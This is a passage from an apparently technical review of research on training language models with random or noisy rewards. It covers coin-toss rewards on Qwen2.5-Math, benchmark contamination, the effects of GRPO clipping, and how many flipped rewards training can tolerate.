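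*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported an even higher starting score of 72.2% for the untrained model without the official chat template, the fixed wrapping that marks a question as part of a conversation. The base model had never trained on such templates. The table compares the final scores in *Spurious Rewards* with each of these starting points.

| Starting score for the untrained model | Gain from coin tosses | Gain from correct rewards |
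|---|---|---|
| 49.4% (official prompt) | 21.4 | 29.1 |
| 64.3% (standardised evaluation) | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| 68.8% (placeholder text) | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| 72.2% (no chat template) | −1.4 | 6.3 |

With 500 problems, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so the coin-toss gains in the last two rows are indistinguishable from zero. The correction also weakens the claim that coin-toss rewards nearly match correct ones. Coin-toss rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards when measured from the original starting score, but 46% when measured from the standardised one.

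However, these comparisons mix evaluation methods. One reader of the critique pointed out publicly that a better evaluation might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, which would leave the gain intact. The critics agreed that a fair test would evaluate both models the same way, but said that the trained models had not been released, as far as they knew. They narrowed their claim to say that a score is weak evidence of improved reasoning if a change of settings can produce the same score. The Spurious Rewards team's later post links to its models, so others can now run the fair test.

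Shao and colleagues repeated the training with all five prompts. With the official prompt and two of the others, the model ended at similar scores, although it had started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%. A better prompt therefore mostly reduced the gain from training. This is evidence that a better evaluation would not simply raise the scores before and after training by the same amount.

Formatting probably caused some of the initial shortfall. With the official prompt, software could read the final answer in only 78.9% of responses. If the unreadable answers had been right as often as the readable ones, fixing the format would have raised the score by 13 points, to about 63%. The format reward produced a similar gain of 13.8 points. But format can't explain everything, because one prompt scored 61.6% with 93.1% of answers readable, while the Latin text scored 68.8% with only 84.1% readable.

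### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. They first repeated the original experiment, and coin-toss rewards again improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Then they gave models that had not been trained with these rewards the first 60% of each test problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word.

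| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, its score was only 2.0%. These results are hard to explain unless the model had seen many of the older problems during training. The pattern matches the original study, where spurious rewards helped on AIME 2024 but did little on AIME 2025.

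However, a model that can reconstruct the missing part of a question may still solve the problem rather than recall its answer. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recall of answers alone can't explain. But when they retold a problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. It may have learned solution methods that depend on familiar wording, which would fall somewhere between memorising answers and reasoning generally.

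To remove contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems by combining random numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five calculation steps each, and separately on 700 with ten steps, keeping 300 of each for testing. The exact answers were often long decimals, which the model almost never got completely right. They therefore gave partial credit:

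reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + 0.000001), 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b the correct one. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.2 earns about 0.9 and an answer of 101 earns about 0.5.

With this accurate reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Rewards based on coin tosses made training unstable and gave at most small, unreliable gains on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's performance.

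Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains the original gains, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The model had not seen the new problems, but they also required long exact calculations without a calculator, and its accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. Coin-toss rewards may have failed because the model had no memorised answers to recall, or because it had no reliable method for the rewards to strengthen. The accurate reward also gave partial credit, while the coin toss gave only 0 or 1, and the results include only two coin-toss runs for each model and difficulty level.

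After coin-toss training, the model's answers overlapped with its earlier answers much more on MATH-500 (0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on ten-step arithmetic (0.25). This difference is also ambiguous, because it would appear if the model had memorised answers or if it consistently solved a familiar type of problem the same way.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of Qwen models and argues that spurious rewards switch them from reasoning to recall. However, some of its tests count every problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This would include problems that the model solved because it had switched to code or had started putting its answer in the box, so these tests can't establish that recall caused the improvement.

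### Prior ability without contamination

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that random rewards help when a model is already good at a task, whether or not it has seen the test. They measure that ability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. A model with a high pass@k can solve the problem, even if it usually doesn't.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained on mathematics and logic puzzles with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The most useful tests were two parts of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Operation uses newly defined mathematical operations, and Counterfactual has questions about imaginary situations. The models had a high pass@k on both. Given only part of an Operation problem, neither model could reproduce the rest.

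| Model and test | Prior ability, as classified | Before training | Coin tosses | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | strong | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | strong | 17.2% | 30.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | weak | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
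| Llama, Operation | strong | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama, Counterfactual | strong | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.8% |

Qwen's gain of 26.4 points on Operation is the best evidence that coin-toss rewards can raise a score without contamination, and it is far too large to be sampling error in the test. Llama's gain of 8.8 points is less convincing. Scores on Operation move in steps of 0.4 points, which suggests that the test has about 250 problems. With that many problems, Llama's gain is only about two standard errors, and it is also the largest of Llama's eleven results.

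The classification isn't a perfect guide either. Qwen had a weak rating on SynLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, but training with coin-toss rewards still raised its score there from 1.5% to 10.2%. Prior ability is also hard to separate from how easily a model shows it. A model that can solve the problems but often uses the wrong format or method would have a high pass@k and a low ordinary score.

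The problem with starting scores also applies here. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that untrained Qwen2.5-7B scores about 67% on MATH-500 without a chat template, well above the 57.5% it reached after coin-toss training. Some of the gain on Operation may have a similar cause, since rewarding format alone raised that score by 10.0 points. The format reward did not produce the remaining 16.4 points.

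Chen and colleagues also argue against contamination as the explanation, and report that coin-toss rewards produced gains in other models. They note that their training datasets are not among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. The model is therefore less likely to have seen their training problems, but a model trained on new problems can still recall test problems from its original training.

### How much of the gain survives?

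Two research groups found that coin-toss training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 under the official prompt. Most of the 21.4-point gain disappears when the untrained model gets a better prompt, leaving between about −1 and 7 points, depending on the starting score. The effect of contamination can't simply be subtracted from that remainder, because a better prompt may also help the model recall problems it has seen. Coin-toss training produced no reliable gain on new arithmetic problems.

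The gain on Operation shows that coin tosses can raise a score without contamination, but not that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In their summary for the ICML 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, they recommend using such rewards as a control when testing new training methods.

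## How can a random reward push a language model in one direction?

Shao and colleagues found that coin-toss rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B consistently across random seeds. Yet with a fair coin, GRPO's updates should cancel on average, because any pattern of rewards within a group is as likely as its opposite, which reverses the sign of every advantage.

The average gradient is still zero if the coin is biased. If three of four responses earn a reward, each of the three has an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth has about −1.73. These add up to zero, and each response is equally likely to be the one without a reward, so each response's advantage averages zero. Mao and colleagues prove that the average gradient is zero whenever chance alone decides which responses earn a reward.

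A single run can still drift far from its starting point, but drift alone would not make most runs improve. To find what pushes runs in one direction, researchers have examined GRPO's clipping rule, the choice of algorithm, the model's existing accuracy, and what it learned before reinforcement learning.

### Clipping and common habits

Clipping uses the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the response. With the usual cap of 20%, a positive advantage stops pushing a token up once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once the ratio is below 0.8. Clipping has no effect on the first of the eight updates that the original experiment made from each batch, because the probabilities have not changed yet.

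Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours behaviours the model already produces often. A token's probability can rise by 0.1 before it reaches the upper limit if it starts at 0.5, but by only 0.002 if it starts at 0.01. One such behaviour in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was reasoning in code, and the answers that used it were more accurate.

This version of the argument leaves out the lower limit. The common token can also fall by 0.1, and the rare one by only 0.002. Whether clipping pushes a token's probability in one direction depends on which limit the token reaches first. Random rewards push a token's log-odds up and down equally hard, so the table compares how far the log-odds must move to reach each limit, assuming that all the other tokens keep their relative probabilities.

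| Starting probability | Push up to the upper limit | Push down to the lower limit | Average effect of clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.23 | down |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.41 | none |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 | up |
| 0.9 | out of reach | 1.25 | up |

When a token is above the upper limit, only negative advantages still affect the update, so its probability tends to fall back. Below the lower limit, only positive advantages do, so it tends to recover. A rare token reaches the upper limit sooner and loses probability on average, while a token with a probability above 50% reaches the lower limit sooner and gains. Clipping can therefore favour common habits, but less strongly than the comparison of 0.1 with 0.002 suggests. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy.

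The main evidence for this explanation is that the average improvement disappeared in a test without clipping. The team had hoped to see clipping make code reasoning more likely, and Nathan Lambert, who worked on this part of the study, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that they saw exactly that. He adds that this helps only if the model's existing habits work well, which would explain why random rewards failed on most other models.

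### Which algorithms stay still?

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues turned the puzzle into a test of algorithms. Since the true gradient under random rewards is zero, an algorithm that follows it should leave a model's average performance unchanged. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of mathematics problems with four algorithms:

- RLOO compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group. It doesn't use clipping or divide by the standard deviation.
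- REBEL compares pairs of responses. It fits the change in their relative log-probabilities to the difference in their rewards, which approximates a natural policy gradient.
- PPO and GRPO both use clipping, and GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

Under RLOO and REBEL, performance stayed flat with random rewards and rose only with correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably even with random rewards, but not always for the better. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another.

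Oertell and colleagues attribute the push to shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation, which can make an algorithm depart from the true gradient. When rewards are fair coin tosses, normalisation can't push the model in a consistent direction, because the advantages still average zero after the division, but it can make the random steps larger. The standard deviation of these rewards is about 0.5, so dividing by it roughly doubles the advantages, and GRPO may drift further than RLOO at the same learning rate. Many optimisers rescale gradients, though, which would undo much of this difference. A rise with one seed and a fall with another looks more like drift than a consistent bias.

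A simpler experiment by Oertell and colleagues does suggest a bias. They trained agents on two options with the same average reward. GRPO tended to favour whichever option was more likely at the start, while plain REINFORCE did not. This agrees with the table above, in which clipping favours options that start above 50%.

Chen and colleagues point out that the language-model experiments used very different settings from the original study. The learning rate was a fifth as large, the batch was half as large, responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and the training problems came from another dataset. A lower learning rate keeps probabilities closer to their starting values, so fewer tokens reach the clipping limits and every algorithm drifts less, which may partly explain the flat curves.

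### Improvement without clipping

Chen and colleagues matched the original settings more closely but got nearly the opposite result. Their runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping, while some clipped runs got worse. They also tried tighter caps of 15% and 10%, with six runs at each. Some of these runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 whatever the cap. They prompted the model to put its final answer in a box, which they say the original prompt didn't do. This difference could affect how much room a model has to improve, but it doesn't obviously explain why removing clipping would help in one study and not in the other.

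They also found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%, which is about four to eight tokens in a response of 4,096. They then proved that, in GRPO's objective, the part without clipping is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction made by the upper limit. They conclude that clipping can't provide a meaningful learning signal.

The bound doesn't establish this, because it compares only sizes, not signs. The large part is random and averages zero, while a small correction could push the same way every time. Suppose each response contributes a push of 17 units in a random direction and a push of 1 unit in a constant direction. Averaged over n responses, the random part shrinks to about 17/√n, so the constant part overtakes it after about 290 responses. A single training step in the original experiment used 1,024. A factor of 17 therefore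 doesn't rule out an effect, though the real correction may be much smaller than the bound allows or may not have a consistent direction.

Runs in which clipping never acted are better evidence. Mao and colleagues trained checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems. In an early set of 55 runs, no token's probability went outside the clipping limits in any of the 27,500 updates. Five of the 15 runs with coin-toss rewards and groups of four responses still gained more than ten percentage points, but none of the 15 runs with coin-toss rewards and groups of eight did. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a large gain in a single run, although it might still make gains more consistent in Qwen.

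### What happens to entropy?

Clipping had a clearer effect on policy entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

An earlier approximation predicted no change under random rewards. Entropy falls when training rewards responses that are already likely, and rises when it rewards unlikely ones. A coin favours neither. Chen and colleagues include the next term in the calculation and find that one unclipped update changes entropy by an average of about

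−c Φ η²

where η is the step size, c is a positive number that depends on the group size, and Φ depends on how lopsided the policy is. For two options with probabilities β and 1 − β,

Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) ln(β / (1 − β))

Φ is positive when β is between 17.6% and 82.4%, so a fairly even policy tends to become more concentrated. Outside that range, Φ is negative and the policy tends to become more even. Chen and colleagues estimated Φ for 500 training questions, using 64 responses per question. Φ was negative for 358 of the questions, which is consistent with the rise in entropy without clipping.

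Random pushes can have a systematic effect even if they average zero, because probability doesn't change in proportion to log-odds. If an option has a probability of 10%, raising its log-odds by 1 increases the probability to 23%, and lowering them by 1 reduces it to 4%. The average of the two is 13.6%, which is higher than the original 10%. The same pushes would reduce a habit at 65%, such as Qwen's use of code, to an average of 62%. Mao and colleagues give a general formula for this kind of effect, which can raise or lower performance depending on the model and the noise.

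A more concentrated policy isn't necessarily better. Chen and colleagues saw scores improve both when entropy rose and when it fell. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping on harder competition problems, its policy became more concentrated, but its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. Concentration helps only if the model's most likely answers are already mostly right.

### Do stronger models suffer less from misassigned rewards?

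Chen and colleagues therefore look for an explanation in the model's existing accuracy. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. We subtract the group's average reward from each correct response's reward and add up the results. Correct rewards give a total of n(G − n)/G, while coin tosses give a total that averages zero. Chen and colleagues call the difference between the two totals "damage". The table shows the totals for groups of 16.

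| Correct responses | Total with correct rewards | Average total with coin tosses | Standard deviation with coin tosses | Wrong responses rewarded, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 12 | 3 | 0 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 | 1 |

Once more than half the responses are correct, further improvement reduces the average damage and its variation. Random rewards for wrong responses also account for a smaller share of the damage. This could explain why Chen and colleagues saw smoother training in models that started near 70% accuracy than in those that started near 50%.

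This doesn't explain why accuracy would rise. The coin-toss total averages zero in every row, so the strong model gets no more useful signal than the weak one. The damage to the strong model is smaller only because it had less to learn from correct rewards. The average damage is the same for two correct responses as for 14, so by this measure random rewards harm a very weak model as little as a very strong one.

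The experiments partly support the idea. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model previously trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients became extremely large and the score dropped sharply. The model also improved with clipping, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, another strong reasoning model, also improved when trained on competition problems that had been too hard for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

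These results show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen2.5-Math, but they are weak evidence against contamination. Chen and colleagues describe the Llama and QwQ families as uncontaminated in one passage, but in another they say that the distilled model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. The stronger models also differ from the weaker ones in much besides accuracy, including how they write out their reasoning.

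### Identical lessons for two models

Mao and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it learns from. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2. One came from the end of pre-training, after training on 3,896 billion tokens of mostly web text. The other came from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully chosen material. Each checkpoint generated four responses to each of 500 arithmetic problems. The researchers assigned rewards to these responses by coin toss and trained both checkpoints on the same responses and rewards, without clipping. They repeated this 16 times with new responses and new coin tosses.

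| Author of the responses | Checkpoint in training | Starting score | Mean gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The coin flips assigned rewards to the same wrong responses for both checkpoints, so the number of misassigned rewards can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more. Something about the model itself must also matter. This shows that Chen and colleagues' calculations leave something out, but it doesn't refute them, because they concern models that learn from their own responses.

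The difference in mean gain is less certain than the best scores suggest. The 95% interval for the difference was −5 to 15 points when both checkpoints learned from the earlier one's responses, and 3 to 19 points when both learned from the later one's. Only one of the six statistical tests Mao and colleagues had planned remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. It showed that the later checkpoint's score changed more, whether up or down, when both learned from the earlier one's responses, but it did not show that the later checkpoint improved more.

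The comparison also depends on how the software extracts an answer. These checkpoints often solved a problem and then invented another, and the main scoring rule could pick up a number from the invented one. Mao and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores everything after the start of a new question. Under this rule, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%. After training, the earlier checkpoint fell to between 21% and 29% on average, while the later one rose to between 38% and 39%. The later checkpoint still ended slightly below where the earlier one began, so its apparent progress may partly come from recovering an ability the model had before mid-training.

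Another experiment tested the role of the prompt. The researchers replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens and trained a later OLMo-2 checkpoint with coin-toss rewards, using 32 seeds for each version of the prompt. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the final score on real problems differed from the starting score by an average of 12.6 points. When the whole prompt was random, the average difference was 1.1 points. Training changed the model's weights by similar amounts in both cases, but only the mathematical instruction led to large changes in how the model did arithmetic.

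Some runs improved and others got worse. With the instruction, the best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, but the mean fell to 17.5%. The prompt seems to determine which behaviour the random updates affect, but not whether that behaviour gets better or worse.

### Reachability and the three stages

Mao and colleagues use the term reachability for how far a model can improve from its current state, given limits on the training method, the information available and the amount of training. Formally, it is the highest average score that any permitted procedure can achieve. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in reachability. For example, two OLMo-2 checkpoints both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic test, but the best run with correct rewards raised one to 8.5% and the other to 55%.

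Coin-toss training measures one part of reachability, namely what a model can achieve without being told which answers are right. Mao and colleagues prove that the rewards carry no such information. Replacing the answer key would not change a coin-toss run that used the same random numbers. The average gain from coin tosses is therefore a lower limit on what the model could gain without feedback on correctness.

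They applied this probe to 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints and described three stages. A dormant model barely improves with either kind of reward. A receptive model improves with correct rewards but not much with random ones. An autodidactic, or self-taught, model can improve with both. The table shows their example of each stage, followed by the last mid-training checkpoint. The means cover four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones.

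| Checkpoint | Starting score | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards | Best final score, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens (dormant) | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 3,896 billion tokens (receptive) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 | 13.0% |
| 5 billion into mid-training (autodidactic) | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 | 77.5% |
| 50 billion into mid-training | 20.5% | 78.9 | −6.7 | 23.5% |

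The first two stages are easy to tell apart, but the third is much less clear. Random rewards produced mean gains above ten points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints. Averaged over all 12, the gain was about 3.7 points, slightly less than at the end of pre-training. A model that starts at 2.5% can't fall far, which favours the earlier checkpoint in this comparison. But the range of outcomes changed in mid-training, where 15 of 96 runs ended at 50% or higher, compared with none of the 200 before mid-training.

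Even these 15 successes depended on lenient scoring. All of them fell below 50% when Mao and colleagues required the answer on a separate line in the requested format, and 11 scored zero. The models gave more correct numbers, but often not in the form the prompt requested.

The timing of the stages also varied between tasks and models. After 462 billion tokens, OLMo-2 could reach 97.5% with correct rewards on questions that required combining facts from the prompt, but only 8.5% on arithmetic. SmolLM2, a smaller model, became receptive but was not autodidactic at any checkpoint tested. In OLMo-3, large gains from random rewards came later in mid-training than in OLMo-2.

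### Best runs and average runs

The best run can improve greatly even if the average run gets worse. In a larger test, Mao and colleagues trained the last mid-training checkpoint on ordinary arithmetic problems with 32 seeds. From a starting score of about 20.5%, the best run reached 78%, but the mean fell to 14% and 15 runs ended at 5% or lower. If final scores were normally distributed around the starting score with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of eight runs would on average be about 28 points above the start, even though training had no average effect.

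Selecting the best run reintroduces correctness information, because someone has to mark the answers to know which run is best. Mao and colleagues show that choosing one of N runs adds at most log₂ N bits, which is 3 bits for eight runs and 5 for 32. Even one bit is enough to choose between a perfect model and a useless one.

Choosing when to stop has the same effect. Of the 96 mid-training runs, 35 reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. The researchers also chose the learning rate and other settings after an exploratory search of 1,224 runs, which they scored using correct answers.

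The best run's updates used no information about correctness, so we know from it that random training can sometimes take the model to that score. To say what random rewards usually do, or to compare two models fairly, we need the mean over all runs. Mao and colleagues define reachability as an average for this purpose, though many of their graphs show the best run.

### What each explanation leaves open

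Clipping is the only proposed cause that gives the updates themselves a consistent direction. It could explain why Shao and colleagues' runs improved so reliably, why GRPO favoured the likelier of two equal options, and why entropy fell in clipped runs. It can't explain large gains in runs where clipping was absent or never active. The two groups that removed it from Qwen's training also disagree about the result.

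The comparison of algorithms shows that a surprising result with GRPO may not apply to reinforcement learning in general. It doesn't explain why GRPO helped Qwen with most seeds in one study but both helped and hurt it in another.

Model strength may explain steadier training and the gains in distilled Llama and QwQ. But nothing in Chen and colleagues' calculation would raise the average score, and two models can respond differently to the same misassigned rewards.

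Earlier training and the prompt help explain why some models can change so much without useful feedback. They don't explain why a change would be an improvement, since many runs under the same conditions collapsed. On present evidence, drift in a model with a usable but unreliable skill is enough to explain an occasional run with very large gains, but not improvement in nearly every run.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. A direct test would train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without clipping, using the same prompt and problems and a fixed number of steps, and would report the mean across many seeds.

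## How many wrong rewards can language-model training tolerate?

A coin toss is the extreme case of an unreliable checker. Most real checkers are right more than half the time, but they make two kinds of error. The false positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong responses that receive a reward, and the false negative rate (FN) is the share of correct responses that don't.

### Correcting rewards for known errors

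An experimenter who knows both error rates can undo their average effect. The method in Wang, Liu and Li (2020), *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, comes down to this when rewards are 0 or 1:

corrected reward = (observed reward − FP) / J

If 20% of correct responses are scored 0 and 20% of wrong ones are scored 1, the correction changes an observed reward of 1 to 1.33 and an observed 0 to −0.33. A correct response then receives 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0, so the corrected reward is unbiased.

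The correction adds variance because it scales up the noise along with the gap between the buttons' average rewards. With error-free rewards, a correct response earns exactly 1, but its corrected reward has a standard deviation of about 0.67. An agent still needs about 137 presses of each button to tell them apart, the same as without the correction. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards converges to the true optimal values, and that the number of samples needed grows by a factor of at most about 1/J². That factor is 2.8 at J = 0.6 and 25 at J = 0.2.

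The correction can change the best policy when the agent controls how long an episode lasts, although it doesn't change which button looks better. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns +1 for every step, up to 200. Wang and colleagues randomly turned some of these rewards into −1. With 70% of them flipped, the average reward per step is −0.4, so the best policy is to drop the pole at once, even though J is still 0.3. At this noise level, a DQN scored an average of 17 with the uncorrected rewards and 186 with the corrected ones.

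They also trained PPO on Atari games, with three training runs for most settings. The table adds up the average scores for five games.

| Noise level | Uncorrected | Corrected, known error rates | Corrected, estimated error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,242 | 17,448 | 18,656 |
| 30% | 5,577 | 12,258 | 10,080 |
| 70% | 1,494 | 12,806 | 11,185 |

Games with large scores, such as Phoenix, dominate these totals. The algorithm estimated the error rates by treating the most common reward for an action in a given state as the true one and counting the exceptions. This works only if the true reward is always the same, so it would fail for buttons A and B, whose payments vary even without errors.

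### Learning, drift and decline

For language models, *Rate or Fate?* predicts how errors affect GRPO over time. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, and let σ be the standard deviation of the observed rewards. On average, the advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ, and p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. The factors p and 1 − p appear because GRPO learns by comparing right and wrong responses, so it has little to compare when nearly all responses are of one kind. If the model never answers correctly, p stays at 1 and even a perfect checker can't help.

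Everything else in the equation is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is positive, wrong answers become rarer and eventually disappear.
- If J is zero, as with coin-toss rewards, the average change is zero and only drift remains.
- If J is negative, wrong answers become more common until they take over.

According to this analysis, any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, and errors only affect how long training takes to reach it, though the delay can be large. When half the answers are wrong, flipping 20% of rewards reduces the speed to 60% of normal, and flipping 40% reduces it to 20%. When only one answer in ten is wrong, the same flip rates reduce it to about 41% and 12%. Late in training with a perfect checker, p falls in proportion to 1/t², so the total number of steps must grow by a factor of about 1.4 to halve p. With any false negatives, p falls in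 proportion to 1/t, so the total must double.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks, validation scores rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives, 16.0 when most were false negatives, and 20.8 without errors.

The equation may explain this difference. On a question the model gets wrong 85% of the time, σ is about 0.21 if all the wrong rewards are false negatives and 0.44 if all are false positives. The model should learn about twice as fast with false negatives. When the model is right most of the time, the equation predicts the reverse.

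### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four rollouts per problem. When they flipped the reward for a problem, they did so for all four rollouts. With 40% of problems flipped, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were flipped. At 50%, where J is zero, the model failed to learn.

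The 5% starting score is probably far too low, so the rise to 72% makes the model look more tolerant of wrong rewards than it is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the untrained model scores about 67% without a chat template. From that baseline, accurate rewards added about 9 points and flipped rewards about 5, so the errors may have removed almost half of the real gain. This comparison is rough because the two evaluations used different settings.

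Lv and colleagues instead argue that rewarding responses with wrong answers does little harm because those responses often contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases common in reasoning, such as "we know that". Its score peaked at 70.2%, then fell because its responses became so long that they were cut off before the final answer. Most of the rise from 5% therefore needs no information about correctness, but this doesn't show that rewarding wrong answers is harmless, since rewards with a J of 0.2 still favour correct answers on average.

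Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, even though J was 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute Llama's lower tolerance to its weaker reasoning.

PPO may have made things worse for a weak model. GRPO would learn nothing from a question that the model always gets wrong, because flipping gives all four rollouts the same reward of 1. PPO compares each reward with a learned baseline, which would be about 0.3 for such a question, so it strengthens all four wrong answers when the rewards are flipped and weakens them when they aren't. These updates cancel on average but add noise, and there are many more questions that a weak model always gets wrong.

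Lv and colleagues also tested learned reward models on open-ended questions, with GPT-4o judging the results on 200 examples. Training with an 85% accurate reward model gave only a 4% net advantage in wins over training with a 75% accurate one. Training with a 65% accurate model did clearly worse. That model's scores were also bunched closely together, so its errors may not be the only reason for the worse results.

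### Flips per group and flips per response

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they expected that flipping individual responses would slow learning without doing much lasting damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that flipping individual responses did more harm.

They trained models with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. They then flipped 10% of test results in four patterns. The table shows the final share of tests passed on 90 other problems, as measured by an accurate checker, with small deductions for wrong formatting.

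| What each flip affects | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All tests for all responses in the group | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test for all responses in the group | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All tests for one response | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| One test for one response | 85.2% | 86.4% |

The differences are uncertain because most rows come from only one or two training runs per model. Still, for both models, every pattern that flipped a whole group did better than both patterns that flipped single responses.

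Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage but leaves its size the same. If this happens to a share f of groups, the average advantage is (1 − f) − f = 1 − 2f times the original. At f = 0.1, the average update is 80% of its original size.

Flipping single responses also creates updates where there should be none. Suppose all eight responses to an easy problem are correct. Flipping the whole group gives every response a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing. But if each response has a 10% chance of being flipped, at least one flip occurs in 57% of such groups. If exactly one response is flipped, that correct response gets an advantage of −2.65. All-correct groups become more common as the model improves, which probably explains part of the difference.

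Plesner and colleagues also increased the share of groups in which every reward was flipped. Averaged over two late tests, Qwen3 8B stayed within 1 point of its normal score with up to 20% of groups flipped. It scored 2 points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the small losses. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. These thresholds come from one model on one set of problems, so they don't establish a general limit.

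### Does correction help language models?

Applying Wang and colleagues' correction directly to GRPO's rewards has no effect, because the correction subtracts one constant and divides by another, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both. Researchers therefore apply corrections after normalisation.

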